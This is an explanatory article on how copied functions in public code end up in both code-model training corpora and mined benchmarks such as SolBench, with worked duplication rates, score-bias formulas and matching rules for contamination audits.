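# Duplicated functions in public code and the contamination of LLM coding benchmarks

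## How copied functions end up in both training data and benchmarks

A code model is a large language model that writes program code, usually from a plain-English description or the beginning of a file. Developers train these models largely on public repositories, the project folders that programmers share on sites such as GitHub. Researchers compare the models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of programming tasks with a method for marking the answers, and they often take the tasks from public repositories too. Because programmers copy a lot of code between repositories, a task taken from one project may appear word for word in many others, some of which may have been used to train a model. A model that answers correctly may have worked out the answer or recalled it, and the score is the same either way.

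The code in question comes in functions. A function is a named block of code that takes some inputs, does one job and usually returns a result. Its first line, the signature, gives the name and the inputs, and the lines below it, the body, do the work. Programmers often put a comment above the signature, a note in ordinary language that the computer ignores. Here is a small function in the language Python:

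```python
# Return the average of a list of numbers.
def average(numbers):
    total = 0
    for x in numbers:
        total += x
    return total / len(numbers)
```

Code-generating models normally learn to predict the next token, which is a word, a symbol or a piece of one, from the tokens before it (Hernández López, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *On Inter-dataset Code Duplication and Data Leakage in Large Language Models*). Developers assemble a training corpus of code and text and run it through the model in batches. After each batch, they adjust the model's internal weights to make the tokens that actually came next slightly more probable. Each time `average` appears in the corpus, its four-line body therefore becomes a slightly more likely continuation of its comment and signature.

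The model's task is almost the same in a mined benchmark, meaning one whose builders take tasks from existing repositories instead of writing them. The builder cuts a function just after the signature. The comment and signature become the prompt, and the body becomes the reference answer. Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automated Smart Contract Generation*, built SolBench this way to test models on Solidity, the main language for programs on the Ethereum blockchain. They took its functions from a corpus in which 86.85% of the functions were surplus copies of others. To mark an answer, they put the model's body back into the original program, run the original and completed versions on the same random inputs, and check for any difference in behaviour. A body can therefore pass even if it uses different variable names or a different method.

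The usual score is pass@1, the share of tasks that a model solves in a single attempt. If a model writes one body for each of 200 functions and 130 of them pass, its pass@1 is 65%. Some testers reduce noise by drawing several attempts per task and averaging the fraction that pass on each task.

### Four types of clone

Copies are rarely perfect, and software engineers have long sorted them, under the name of clones, into four types. Hernández López and colleagues give the standard definitions. A Type 1 clone differs from the original only in comments, spacing or layout:

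```python
# mean of a list
def average(numbers):
    total = 0
    for x in numbers: total += x
    return total / len(numbers)
```

In a Type 2 clone the programmer has also changed names, literal values or data types, while the structure stays the same:

```python
def mean_score(scores):
    s = 0
    for v in scores:
        s += v
    return s / len(scores)
```

A Type 3 clone adds, removes or alters whole statements:

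```python
def mean_score(scores):
    if len(scores) == 0:
        return 0
    s = 0
    for v in scores:
        s += v
    return s / len(scores)
```

A Type 4 clone does the same job with different code:

```python
def average(numbers):
    return sum(numbers) / len(numbers)
```

For an audit of a benchmark, coarser terms are more convenient. A Type 1 clone is an exact duplicate, provided that the comparison ignores comments and layout; on a comparison of raw text it would only be a near-duplicate. Types 2 and 3 are near-duplicates, functions that differ from each other by small edits. Type 4 is a semantic duplicate, which solves the same task in different text. (That last term is a bit wider than Type 4, because a forum post that states the task in prose is also a semantic duplicate, though it is not a clone of any code.)

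A near-duplicate in the training corpus might not contain the right answer. The original `average` crashes on an empty list because it divides by zero, while the Type 3 version returns 0. A model that memorized and reproduced the Type 3 version would fail any test that included an empty list.

### The route from one repository to a test score

Suppose a programmer publishes `average` in a small statistics project, and over the years 300 other projects copy it. Such copying is ordinary. In *Some From Here, Some From There*, Gharehyazie, Ray and Filkov searched 5,753 Java projects on GitHub for clones, excluding projects that GitHub recorded as forks (copies of a whole repository). Clones shared between projects made up 10% to 30% of all clones and ranged from a few lines to entire repositories. Longer clones were less likely to be shared. Of distinct clones with at least 20 tokens, 34% appeared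 in more than one project, compared with only 7% of those with at least 50 tokens, roughly the size of an average Java method (Java's word for a function). The search accepted only exact matches of syntactic structure, so it missed copies that programmers had since adapted.

Larger surveys have also found duplicated code. Hernández López and colleagues cite a study of 4.5 million GitHub projects by Lopes and colleagues, in which 70% of the code consisted of clones of existing files. They also cite work by Golubev and Bryksin on 23,000 Java projects, in which single methods were copied more often than whole files.

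That difference between methods and files matters when someone builds a training corpus, because corpus builders remove duplicates file by file. The best-documented case is The Stack, a large open corpus of public code. Kocetkov, Li and colleagues (2022), in *The Stack*, first kept one copy of each set of identical files, which cut 51.76 billion files to 5.28 billion. They then removed another 38.6% of the permissively licensed files as near-duplicates. They counted two files as near-duplicates when their Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct tokens they share divided by the number of distinct tokens across both, exceeded 0.85.

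For version 2, Lozhkov, Li and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.7 and compared runs of five tokens (*StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*, 2024). Version 1 had compared single tokens, according to *Git History Is a Pangenome* (Chopra, 2026). From each group of similar files, the version 2 team kept one, preferring repositories with more stars and forks. Comparing billions of files pair by pair is infeasible, so both teams estimated similarity with MinHash, which applies 256 hash functions to every run of tokens in a file and keeps the smallest value from each function. The share of these minima on which two files agree approximates their Jaccard similarity. An index then brings together files whose minima match in blocks.

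Now take two of the files that contain `average`, say a game's scoring module and a school's grade book. Each has 1,000 distinct runs of five tokens. The copied function accounts for about 20 of them, and the files have nothing else in common. Their similarity is

20 / (1,000 + 1,000 − 20) ≈ 0.01.

The similarity threshold is 0.7. Two files with *n* distinct runs each, *s* of them shared, have a similarity of *s* / (2*n* − *s*), which reaches 0.7 only when *s* is at least about 82% of *n*. If the projects had copied a whole utility file and left it unchanged, the filter would have kept only one copy. Since they pasted the function into files of their own, every copy stays in the corpus.

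Newer corpora also compare whole files. Hugging Face's *The Stack v3*, released in 2026, groups files at the same threshold of 0.7. Its training set keeps one file from each group, while its full version keeps all the near-duplicates for users who want to do their own filtering. The trade report *Fresh Data for Coding Models* adds that version 3 fixes a bug that had made version 2 discard more files than its builders intended. *UltraData-Code* (2026) describes a more lenient pipeline that keeps half the files in each group of near-duplicates.

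Chopra found that, in a sample of 306 repositories, the median repository still had 4.5% of its source code in passages of at least 128 bytes that also occurred in its other files, even after near-duplicate files were removed. This figure is a lower bound, and it excludes copies in other people's repositories, which matter most here. To catch either kind of copy, a corpus builder would have to compare passages rather than only whole files.

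Builders of training corpora also filter out known tests. Lozhkov and colleagues deleted files that contained solutions or descriptions from HumanEval and MBPP, two published sets of Python exercises, or matching text from three other benchmarks. This kind of filter can only cover benchmarks that already exist. Their code came from a September 2023 archive snapshot, while SolBench appeared later and draws on contracts up to 2024.

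So the builder of a new mined benchmark finds `average` and turns one copy into a task. A careful builder removes duplicates from the benchmark, but the copies in the training corpus remain. The model receives the comment and signature, which appeared in its training data perhaps 300 times, always or nearly always followed by the same body. The benchmark is now contaminated, meaning that test items or duplicates of them are in the model's training data, even if nobody was careless or dishonest.

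### Why the number of copies matters

A model can't necessarily reproduce a function from its training data. Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, using OLMo-3, whose training data is public. They gave the model a training function's signature and some of the code before it, then compared the continuation with the original. For Python functions from one part of the data, the larger OLMo-3 model reproduced 1.6% nearly verbatim. A checkpoint saved before the model trained on that part already reproduced 1.2%. The sampled functions were 10 to 50 lines long and had some distinctive logic, so these rates are weak evidence about short generic helpers, which a model could more easily get right whether or not it had trained on a copy.

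Within the Python sample, functions that the model reproduced nearly verbatim averaged 4.76 textual near-duplicates in the training data, compared with 0.22 for functions that it reproduced neither in wording nor in behaviour. This correlation could also arise because programmers copy simple functions more often and simple functions are easier to predict.

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) used an experiment on English text to separate the effect of repetition from that of how easy a text is. They inserted book passages, biographies and the test sets of several benchmarks into a training corpus, each a randomly assigned number of times from 0 to 256. Random assignment kept easy texts from collecting in the high-count groups. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens, along with otherwise identical models without the insertions.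 Memorisation depended on how frequent a text was relative to the size of the corpus, so when a text was inserted the same number of times in both corpora, models trained on the smaller one memorised it better. Models could also forget a text if it stopped appearing later in training.

Hubble contains no comparable experiment on code, so applying the result to functions is an inference, but a fairly safe one. *FictionalQA* (2025) describes the link between repetition and extractable memorisation as the most widely corroborated result in the literature. A corpus as large as the training set of The Stack v3, which *Fresh Data for Coding Models* puts at about 4.9 trillion tokens, dilutes any fixed number of copies, but a larger crawl of GitHub also gathers more copies of a popular function. Forgetting is unlikely to reduce memorisation much either, since copies scattered over hundreds of repositories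 will tend to appear throughout training.

*Merlin* (2026) summarises two older findings that give a rough idea of how strongly duplication affects memorisation. Carlini and colleagues found that memorisation grows log-linearly with the number of copies, so going from 10 copies to 100 adds about as much as going from 1 to 10. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye found that near-copies contribute about 0.8 times as much as exact ones. If that holds for code, a count of exact duplicates alone understates a model's exposure to a function during training.

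### Where the copies sit

Duplicated code causes different problems depending on whether the copies are in the training data, the test data or both. *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code* (Allamanis, 2019) described these problems when researchers usually split one collection of code into training and test sets. Duplicates within the training set give the copied code extra weight, so the model fits it at the expense of the rest. Duplicates within the test set make the score count one task several times. When copies appear in both sets, the model can answer from memory, which makes it seem to generalise better than it does.

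The effect within the test part has an exact form. Let *d* be the duplication rate, the share of items that are surplus copies: all items minus distinct items, divided by all items. Then

reported score = (1 − *d*) × (average over distinct items) + *d* × (average over surplus copies).

If one function occurs five times in a ten-item test and five others occur once each, the test has six distinct items, so *d* is 0.4. A model that solves the repeated function and two of the others has solved half of the distinct items but scores 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.7. A model that fails the repeated function and solves three of the others has also solved half, but scores 0.3. Duplicates within a test can therefore raise or lower a score, while duplicates across training and test data normally raise it.

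Allamanis also measured duplication in ten collections that researchers were using at the time. Concode, a set of single Java methods, had the highest rate, at 68.7%, while the collections of whole files ranged from 4.7% to 24.8%.

For language models, one team usually assembles the training corpus and another builds the benchmark, both from the same public code. Hernández López and colleagues call the overlap between the two datasets inter-dataset duplication. The corpus team filters out some of the copies within the training data, and the benchmark team removes copies within the test, but copies shared between the two remain unless someone also compares the corpus with the benchmark.

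In the more familiar kind of leak, benchmark authors put their tasks and answers online and the next web crawl collects them, as Wei and colleagues note for standard test sets. A corpus builder who knows the benchmark can then search for its text and delete it. Copied functions, however, are in public code before the benchmark exists, and the text to delete lies in ordinary project files. Chopra gives an example from SWE-bench, a benchmark that asks models to repair real bugs in 12 Python projects. After the maintainers merged a repair, its lines survived in a median of 18 later versions of the files concerned. A corpus built from the projects' full history therefore contains the answer many times, even if its builders delete the one file that matches the benchmark.

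Chen and colleagues published SolBench on GitHub, so the training data for a model trained after its release may include the same function both in contracts that reuse it and as a numbered test item. Keeping a benchmark private would prevent only the second kind of leak.

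## Counting copies in the source code and removing them from the benchmark

The search that finds copies to remove from a mined benchmark also gives the duplication rate. The auditor splits the repositories into units (files or functions) and deletes whatever the comparison should ignore, such as comments. A hash function then turns the remaining text of each unit into a short value. Identical texts always get the same value, and different texts almost never do. Sorting by this value groups the copies, and the size of each group is the copy count of one distinct unit. If *N* units fall into *n* groups, the duplication rate is (*N* − *n*) / *N* and the average copy count is *N* / *n*.

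The program only has to read each unit once, so this works even on hundreds of millions of functions. The result depends heavily on what the auditor ignores, though. Here is a getter, a function that only returns a stored value, in Solidity:

```solidity
// Returns the balance of an account.
function balanceOf(address who) public view returns (uint256) {
    return balances[who];
}
```

Suppose a corpus contains this function and five copies of it. One copy is identical, one has a reworded comment, one has all its code on a single line, one has `who` renamed to `account`, and one has no comment.

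| What the auditor compares | Functions | Distinct | Duplication rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text, including comments | 6 | 5 | 17% |
| Full text, commented functions only | 5 | 4 | 20% |
| Code without comments or layout | 6 | 2 | 67% |
| Code without comments, layout or names | 6 | 1 | 83% |

Ignoring names catches the most copies, but it can also merge functions that do different things. A getter that returns `allowances[who]` has the same structure as the one above, so the two look identical once the auditor has replaced every name with a placeholder. In a language with many getters, this method would wrongly count many independently written ones as copies.

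### Files, functions and very short code

The duplication rate also depends on whether files or functions are counted. *DéjàVu* (Lopes et al., 2017), a GitHub survey reprinted in full in Máj's *Analyzing Large Code Repositories* (2023), counted files. It excluded forks and hashed 428 million files, of which 85 million were distinct. The abstract puts the share of copies at 70%, but these counts give 80%. The lower figure matches the unweighted average of the rates for the four languages, which were 40% for Java, 71% for Python, 73% for C++ and 94% for JavaScript. The pooled rate is higher because JavaScript supplied 61% of the files.

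Yang, Martins and colleagues (2017), in *Stack Overflow in Github*, split almost the same collection of Python projects into functions. Of the 290.7 million functions they found, 40.1 million were distinct, so 86% were surplus copies, compared with 71% of the files. A file with one new function counts as a new file, even if its author copied all the others.

The same pattern is stronger in Java. Golubev and Bryksin (2021), in *On the Nature of Code Cloning in Open-Source Java Projects*, looked for identical methods in projects that had no owner or fork in common. Only 2.3% of the matching pairs came from identical files, so counting identical files would have missed nearly all of them.

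Ignoring comments and layout matters less for functions than the toy example suggests. When Yang and colleagues did so, the number of distinct Python functions fell from 40.1 million to 35.9 million and the duplication rate rose from 86.2% to 87.7%. It can matter more for files. Of the matching file pairs Golubev and Bryksin found between unconnected projects, 31.5% had different hashes. In all 50 of the pairs they inspected, the hashes differed because of spacing or comments, often a changed copyright notice.

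The rule that Yang and colleagues used can produce false matches on short code. It reduces a function to a list of its words and how often each occurs, discarding operators and word order, so two functions that differ only in testing `a > b` or `a < b` match. A few false matches hardly change the total in a census, but a benchmark builder who deleted items on this basis could lose valid test cases.

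Very short functions are also the ones that programmers repeat most. All ten of the most-copied Python functions in the study by Yang and colleagues were two lines long. Several were standard methods with a single statement, such as one that returns the object itself, and four came from a generated file that converts text between character encodings. Stubs, which have an empty or placeholder body, also inflate the count. Golubev and Bryksin avoided most of this inflation by counting only methods with at least 19 tokens. Only 11.8 million of their 38.6 million methods were that long, so a count with no minimum length consists mostly of very short functions.

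Small files have little effect on the duplication rate for whole files. In *DéjàVu*, dropping all files under 50 tokens changed each language's rate by about two points at most, even though the most frequent file, the empty one, occurred about 2.2 million times in the Python projects alone.

Generated code is harder to deal with, because a generator usually fills in different names each time. Golubev and Bryksin inspected 50 methods that each had more than 10,000 clones at a similarity threshold of 75%. Most came from generated files, and the rest were `equals` methods, which programming tools often generate too. Only 3% to 4% of the clones of these methods were exact. Counting only exact duplicates therefore misses most generated code, but if near-duplicates are included, generated code can make up most of the total. Yang and colleagues found a single file with 80,452 functions that differed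 only in a number.

Copied libraries also raise the duplication rate. *DéjàVu* reports that only 6% of the JavaScript projects included the folder where the package manager npm stores downloaded libraries, but those folders held almost 70% of all the JavaScript files. A study of how programmers borrow from each other should probably exclude this code. An audit of benchmark contamination should include it, because training on 300 copies of a library function has the same effect on a model whether people or package managers made the copies. Getters and stubs are weaker evidence of contamination, since a model could write them correctly without having trained on any copy. The simplest way to account for these short functions is to report the rate at two or three minimum lengths.

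### SolBench's two duplication rates

Chen and colleagues started from DISL, a dataset of 514,506 Solidity files from contracts on Ethereum. The files were already distinct. The team extracted every function with a comment directly above it, because the comment would later form part of the prompt, and got 2,609,128 functions, about five per file. Comparing the full text of comment, signature and body left 342,975 distinct functions. Hence

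duplication rate = (2,609,128 − 342,975) / 2,609,128 = 86.85%

average copy count = 2,609,128 / 342,975 ≈ 7.6.

They next had to find out which functions their testing tools could handle. To do this they added an unused variable to each function, which leaves its behaviour unchanged but makes the tools treat it as modified, and then ran the original and the modified version against each other. Many functions failed. Some needed data that the contract keeps on the blockchain, such as the address of its owner, and others created new tokens, which the test environment did not allow. Chen and colleagues ran this check on all the copies, not just on one from each group, and 694,953 passed. After they removed duplicates from these, 28,825 functions in 7,604 contracts remained, and these are SolBench. Among the functions that passed,

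duplication rate = (694,953 − 28,825) / 694,953 ≈ 95.9%

average copy count = 694,953 / 28,825 ≈ 24.

The check raised the duplication rate by nine points, which a random loss of copies would not do. It passed 26.6% of all copies. If it had picked them at random, at least 26.6% of the distinct functions, or about 91,000, should have kept a copy, and more where functions had many copies and so many chances to keep one. Only 8.4% did. The functions with a passing copy averaged at least 24 copies each, while the rest averaged at most 6.1.

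This is probably because code that runs without stored data tends to be general-purpose, such as helpers for arithmetic or for converting numbers to text. A programmer can paste such a helper into any contract unchanged. Code that depends on one contract's variables is harder to reuse and to test in isolation.

Chen and colleagues looked for bias in this step. They sorted the contracts into ten categories, such as tokens, games and marketplaces, and found that the check removed between 88.5% and 96% of functions in each. They conclude from this that SolBench preserves the diversity of real contracts. The comparison is reassuring about subject matter, but it can't show whether the check kept heavily copied functions at a higher rate, since that could happen equally in every category. The totals show that it did happen overall. SolBench therefore consists of functions that were more widely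 copied than the rest of its source, even though it contains each only once.

Both rates are also lower bounds on copying among these commented functions, because changing one word in a comment makes a copy count as distinct, as in the first row of the table of getters. The 28,825 functions in the finished benchmark have only 17,936 distinct signatures, so 10,889 of them repeat a signature that another item already has. Some of these will do different things under the same name, but others are probably near-duplicates that the exact comparison missed.

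### Why censuses disagree

Other counts of Solidity code give quite different results. In *Identifying and Characterizing Semantic Clones of Solidity Functions*, Sannini, Salzano and colleagues (2026) downloaded 203,033 source files for contracts that were still in use in 2024 or later. When they ignored spaces and tabs, 82,337 distinct files remained, a duplication rate of 59.4%. In two earlier studies they cite, Kondo and colleagues classed 79.2% of verified contracts as clones, while Khan and colleagues compared functions in 33,073 contracts and found a clone rate of 30.1%, with 27.0% exact duplicates.

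The last figure seems impossible to square with SolBench's 86.85%, but the size of the corpus could account for a lot of the difference. A copy only counts if the other copy is in the corpus too. Suppose every distinct function in DISL had the average 7.6 copies, each in a different file, and an auditor drew a random 6.4% of the files, which is about the size of Khan's sample. For a fraction *p* of the files and *c* copies per function, the share of the drawn functions that are distinct is

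(1 − (1 − *p*)^*c*) / (*p* × *c*) = (1 − 0.936^7.6) / (0.064 × 7.6) ≈ 0.81.

The duplication rate in the sample would be about 19%, even though the amount of copying had not changed. Real copy counts are uneven, which would push the sample's rate back up, so 30% is not surprising. Restricting the sample to commented functions may add to the gap. About three-quarters of the functions in the files that Sannini and colleagues collected had no comment, and the commented quarter plausibly contains more library code, which people copy together with its comments.

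Allamanis explains the modest rates in most of his ten datasets the same way. The datasets were far smaller than the *DéjàVu* corpus, and their builders had already removed many unpopular projects and exact copies. Besides Concode, three of the ten consisted of single functions, with rates of only 9.2%, 20.3% and 31.5%, so counting functions does not guarantee a high rate.

Golubev and Bryksin report that 35.4% of the Java methods above their minimum length had no clone, which means that 64.6% had at least one. This figure must be converted before it can be compared with these duplication rates, because it counts the originals along with the copies. If every method in a corpus occurred exactly twice, 100% would have a clone but the duplication rate would be 50%.

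| Census | Unit | What counts as a copy | Duplication rate | Copies per distinct unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, all extracted functions | Commented Solidity functions | Identical text | 86.9% | 7.6 |
| Chen and colleagues, functions that passed the check | Commented Solidity functions | Identical text | 95.9% | 24.1 |
| Yang and colleagues | Python functions | Identical text | 86.2% | 7.3 |
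| Máj, reprinting *DéjàVu* | Files in four languages | Identical text | 80.2% | 5.0 |
| Allamanis, Concode | Java methods | Similar names and values | 68.7% | 3.2 |
| Sannini and colleagues | Solidity files | Identical apart from spacing | 59.4% | 2.5 |

Solidity and Python have nearly the same rate of duplicated functions, but the rates were measured differently. Yang and colleagues counted functions in all Python files, including duplicate files, whereas DISL, the Solidity dataset, had no duplicate files left. Since the Solidity rate excludes those copies, Solidity programmers may well copy more than Python programmers.

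Programmers can keep writing new code even when the duplication rate is high. In *Growth and Duplication of Public Source Code over Time*, Rousseau, Di Cosmo and Zacchiroli (2019) studied an archive of 4 billion distinct source files and found that the output of never-before-seen files had grown exponentially for more than 40 years.

### How copies inside a test change its score

If Chen and colleagues had used all 694,953 functions as test items, a few popular functions could have decided the result. The formula given earlier for this effect follows from how testers average scores.

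Let a test have *N* items, made up of *n* distinct functions. Function *i* occurs *c*ᵢ times, and *s*ᵢ is 1 if the model passes it and 0 if it fails. For simplicity, assume that the model gets the same result on every copy. The score is then

score = (1/*N*) × Σ *c*ᵢ*s*ᵢ.

Each *c*ᵢ consists of one original and *c*ᵢ − 1 surplus copies, so the sum splits in two:

score = (1/*N*) × Σ *s*ᵢ + (1/*N*) × Σ (*c*ᵢ − 1)*s*ᵢ.

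The first sum is *n* times the mean over distinct functions. The second is *N* − *n* times the mean over surplus copies. Since the duplication rate *d* is (*N* − *n*)/*N*, the share *n*/*N* is 1 − *d*, and

score = (1 − *d*) × (mean over distinct items) + *d* × (mean over surplus copies).

For example, if a test has three functions with 8, 1 and 1 copies, seven of its ten items are surplus copies, so *d* is 0.7. A model that passes the first and third functions but fails the second has a mean of 2/3 over distinct functions. Its mean over the surplus copies is 1, because all seven are copies of the first function. Its score is 0.3 × 2/3 + 0.7 × 1 = 90%, compared with 67% after the builder removes the surplus copies.

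Subtracting the mean over distinct items from both sides gives the bias on its own:

bias = *d* × (mean over surplus copies − mean over distinct items).

In this example, the bias is 0.7 × (1 − 2/3), or 23 percentage points. The bias disappears if the surplus copies are as hard as the average function, however many there are. In practice they are probably easier, since programmers copy a lot of simple code and copied code appears more often in training data. For the functions that passed SolBench's check, *d* is 0.959. If a model scored ten points higher on the surplus copies than on the distinct functions, leaving the copies in would have raised its score by 9.6 points.

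Copies also make a score look more precise than it is. The usual margin of error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items, but a second copy of a function adds no information if the model always gets the same result on both. With 24 copies per function, the margin calculated from all 694,953 items would be too narrow by a factor of at least √24, or nearly five.

### Choosing what to delete

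Before removing copies, a benchmark builder has to decide which parts of two functions must match. For SolBench, Chen and colleagues compared whole functions, including the comment. One reason was that a model would tend to give identical answers to identical prompts. Their rule doesn't fully prevent repeated prompts, because it keeps two functions that have the same comment and signature but different bodies. A model given only the comment and signature can't tell which body is the expected answer. Comparing only the prompts would remove one of the two functions, but a real variant would be lost. Comparing only the code would remove copies with reworded comments, which SolBench's rule keeps. For a test of code completion, comparing only the code seems the best starting point, with a separate search for repeated prompts.

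To find near-duplicates, Allamanis extracted the names and literal values from each file and compared them using Jaccard similarity. He treated two files as duplicates if their similarity exceeded 0.8 when he counted each name or value once and 0.7 when he counted repetitions. He checked 200 of the resulting pairs by hand and found no false matches, and the results changed little when he moved the thresholds. To save time, he also assumed that if A matches B and B matches C, all three belong in one group. A long chain of small edits can therefore group quite different files together, though he found that this did not affect accuracy.

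These settings suit whole files, and Allamanis excluded files with fewer than 20 names and values. In short functions, a small edit lowers the similarity much more. Two functions with 40 distinct tokens each that differ in one have a similarity of 39/41, or 0.95, well above a threshold of 0.8. With four distinct tokens each, the same difference gives 3/5, or 0.6, well below the threshold. The function bodies in SolBench average 81 tokens over 9.4 lines, so a threshold would work for many of them, but the shortest would need a separate rule.

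Sannini and colleagues point out that collections of smart contracts for security research typically overlook clones, which can inflate the measured performance of tools. *Large Language Models at the Intersection of Software Engineering and Software Security* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) likewise lists duplicated data among the recurring threats to validity in its field. But removing duplicates from datasets of vulnerable code requires more caution, because a vulnerable function and its repaired version are often near-duplicates. Sannini and colleagues give the example of a transfer function that deducts money from the sender's balance without checking whether the payment went through. A programmer could repair it by changing a line or two. A similarity filter might group the two versions and delete one, although the pair is a good test of whether a tool recognises the flaw. For such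 data it is safer to delete only exact duplicates and to keep each group of near-duplicates together in either the training set or the test set.

The builder also has to choose which copy to keep. The choice matters for SolBench because the model usually receives some of the contract code that comes before the function. In Chen and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o-mini had a pass@1 of 38.88% with no such context and 88.87% with about 4,000 tokens of it. Two identical functions can therefore differ in difficulty if one contract defines the necessary variables above the function and the other defines them below.

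Auditors sometimes compare the date of a test item with a model's cutoff date, and a recent copy can make an old function look new. Golubev and Bryksin found a 1997 Java program for comparing files that someone had uploaded again, slightly modified, in 2018. Keeping the oldest known copy, or at least recording its date, avoids this mistake.

Where a team divides one collection into a training part and a test part, the way it divides them matters as much as the filter. Allamanis works out what happens when each file goes into the training part at random with probability *k*. A group of *v* copies ends up on both sides with probability

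1 − *k*^*v* − (1 − *k*)^*v*.

A random split that puts 60% of files on one side has a 48% chance of separating a pair of duplicates and a 91% chance of dividing a group of five. The alternative is to assign whole projects to one side or the other. In Java-Large, which has about 1.9 million files, a random split left an average of 24.1% of the test files with a near-duplicate in the training part. With the split by project supplied with the dataset, the share fell to 8.9%.

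Splitting by project keeps copies within one project together, but not copies in different projects, which is why 8.9% remained. It may help less for single functions. In Golubev and Bryksin's Java data, 31.9% of methods had clones only in their own project and 32.7% had clones in other projects, so a project split would handle only about half of the methods that have clones. SolBench has no training set, but anyone who fine-tunes a model on other contracts from DISL and tests it on SolBench would face the same problem. They would first have to search those contracts for copies of every test function.

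### Copies that remain in public code

Chen and colleagues removed 666,128 surplus copies from the test, which gave every distinct function the same weight. The copies are still in the public contracts, along with any that failed the executability check, so a model may have trained on many of them.

Removing copies can make this exposure harder to notice, because a function that had two copies and one that had two hundred then look the same in the benchmark. A builder can avoid this by storing the copy count from the census with each item. But that count describes only the code the benchmark was drawn from. To learn how many copies a particular model trained on, an auditor has to search the model's training corpus or a similar public one, as Chen and colleagues did with The Stack.

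## Searching an open training corpus for copies of the test functions

To find out whether a model could have trained on a test function, an auditor searches the training corpus for code that matches the function's reference answer. The overlap is the share of test items with at least one match, and it depends heavily on what the auditor counts as a match. Strict rules need little computing but miss edited copies. More tolerant rules usually need more computing, and they also match code that nobody copied.

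### Five matching rules

Take this Solidity function as the test item:

```solidity
function add(uint a, uint b) internal pure returns (uint) {
    return a + b;
}
```

Suppose the corpus contains two edited copies, one with `b` renamed to `c` and the other with `a` and `b` renamed to `x` and `y`. It also contains `sub`, which differs from the original only in its name and a minus sign. A good rule would accept the two copies and reject `sub`, which gives a different answer.

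Comparing hashes, as in a census of copies, is the matching rule that takes the least compute. Even after the usual clean-up of comments and whitespace, as in *Code2Doc* (2025), it finds neither copy here, because changing a single letter changes the hash.

The next rule, n-gram overlap, counts two pieces of code as a match if they share a run of *n* consecutive tokens, where *n* is often 13. The function `add` has 22 tokens and therefore ten runs of 13, all of which contain `b`, so renaming `b` leaves no match. But `sub` still matches, because the 13 tokens from the first bracket to the end of the signature are the same in both functions. The rule gets all three cases in this example wrong.

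Jaccard similarity allows for partial matches. The distinct tokens in `add` are nine words (`function`, `add`, `uint`, `a`, `b`, `internal`, `pure`, `returns`, `return`), four kinds of bracket, a comma, a semicolon and a plus sign, which makes 16. `sub` also has 16 and shares 14 of them, so there are 18 distinct tokens across both:

similarity of `add` and `sub` = 14 / 18 ≈ 0.78.

If a copy of `add` has `c` in place of `b`, it shares 15 tokens with the original, out of 17 across both:

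similarity after renaming one variable = 15 / 17 ≈ 0.88.

Renaming both variables gives 14 / 18 again, so this harmless edit lowers the similarity as much as replacing addition with subtraction. Comparing single tokens also ignores order, so a function returning `a - b` has a similarity of 1 with one returning `b - a`. Comparing runs of two or five tokens accounts for order, but then each renamed variable keeps several runs from matching.

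Calculating the similarity of every test item to every training file would take too long, so auditors estimate it with MinHash, as corpus builders do. A hash function puts tokens in an effectively random order, so each distinct token in two code functions is equally likely to come first. The two functions have the same smallest hash value when that first token is one they share, and the probability of this equals their Jaccard similarity. With 256 hash functions, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.02 when the true similarity is 0.9.

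To avoid comparing every pair even in this form, the auditor cuts each list of smallest values into *b* blocks of *r* values and looks only at pairs that agree on a whole block. For a pair with similarity *J*, the chance of this is

1 − (1 − *J*^*r*)^*b*.

With 25 blocks of 10 values, the chance of finding a pair is 2% at a similarity of 0.5, 51% at 0.7, 94% at 0.8 and more than 99.9% at 0.9. These settings would miss about half of the pairs exactly at a threshold of 0.7. Shorter blocks miss fewer pairs but leave more to check.

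Edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. Renaming `b` to `c` takes two substitutions in 79 characters, so the edit similarity is 1 − 2/79, or 0.97. A longer name requires more edits, so renaming `b` to `amount` would lower the similarity to 0.87. To find copies inside files, the auditor slides a window along the text and recalculates the distance at every position, which makes this rule very slow.

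The last rule compares syntax trees, which represent the structure of a program. In such a tree, an `if` statement is a node whose branches are its condition and its body. A comparison tool parses both pieces of code, usually discards names and layout, and measures how much structure they share. If the tool discards names, renaming makes no difference, but if it also discards operators, `sub` becomes a perfect match.

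| Matching rule | `b` renamed | Both variables renamed | `sub` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact hash | No match | No match | No match |
| Shared run of 13 tokens | No match | No match | Match |
| Jaccard similarity, single tokens | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Jaccard similarity, runs of two | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Jaccard similarity, runs of five | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| Edit similarity | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
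| Syntax tree without names or operators | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

No threshold in any row accepts both copies and rejects `sub`. With runs of five tokens, `sub` scores higher than either copy. The function's short length makes this a hard case, but mined benchmarks contain many short functions.

### A two-stage search inside files

Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, combined edit distance with syntax trees. They searched for the reference solutions to all 164 problems in HumanEval and the 500 in MBPP's test set. One of their corpora was the Python part of StarCoderData, a filtered subset of The Stack and the training data of the StarCoder models. The other was the GitHub part of the Pile, an older collection of text and code. The search had four steps:

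1. Slide a window of the same length as the solution through every file, one character at a time, and calculate the edit similarity at each position on a scale from 0 to 100.
2. Keep the 500 passages with the highest scores for each solution.
3. Compare these passages with the solution in Dolos, a plagiarism detector for programming courses, which gives a second score based on syntax trees.
4. Give each passage the higher of its two scores. If the best passage has a score of 100, count the solution as seen in training.

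The 60 GB of Python code has about 60 billion starting positions, so 500 solutions require about 30 trillion comparisons. Riddell and colleagues estimated that searching the code for MBPP alone would take 520,000 processor hours, or about three weeks on 1,000 processors. Comparing trees takes even longer, so they did it only for the 500 highest-scoring passages for each solution. They chose 500 partly by inspection. For 95% of the MBPP solutions, the 500th passage scored below 72 and no longer resembled the solution.

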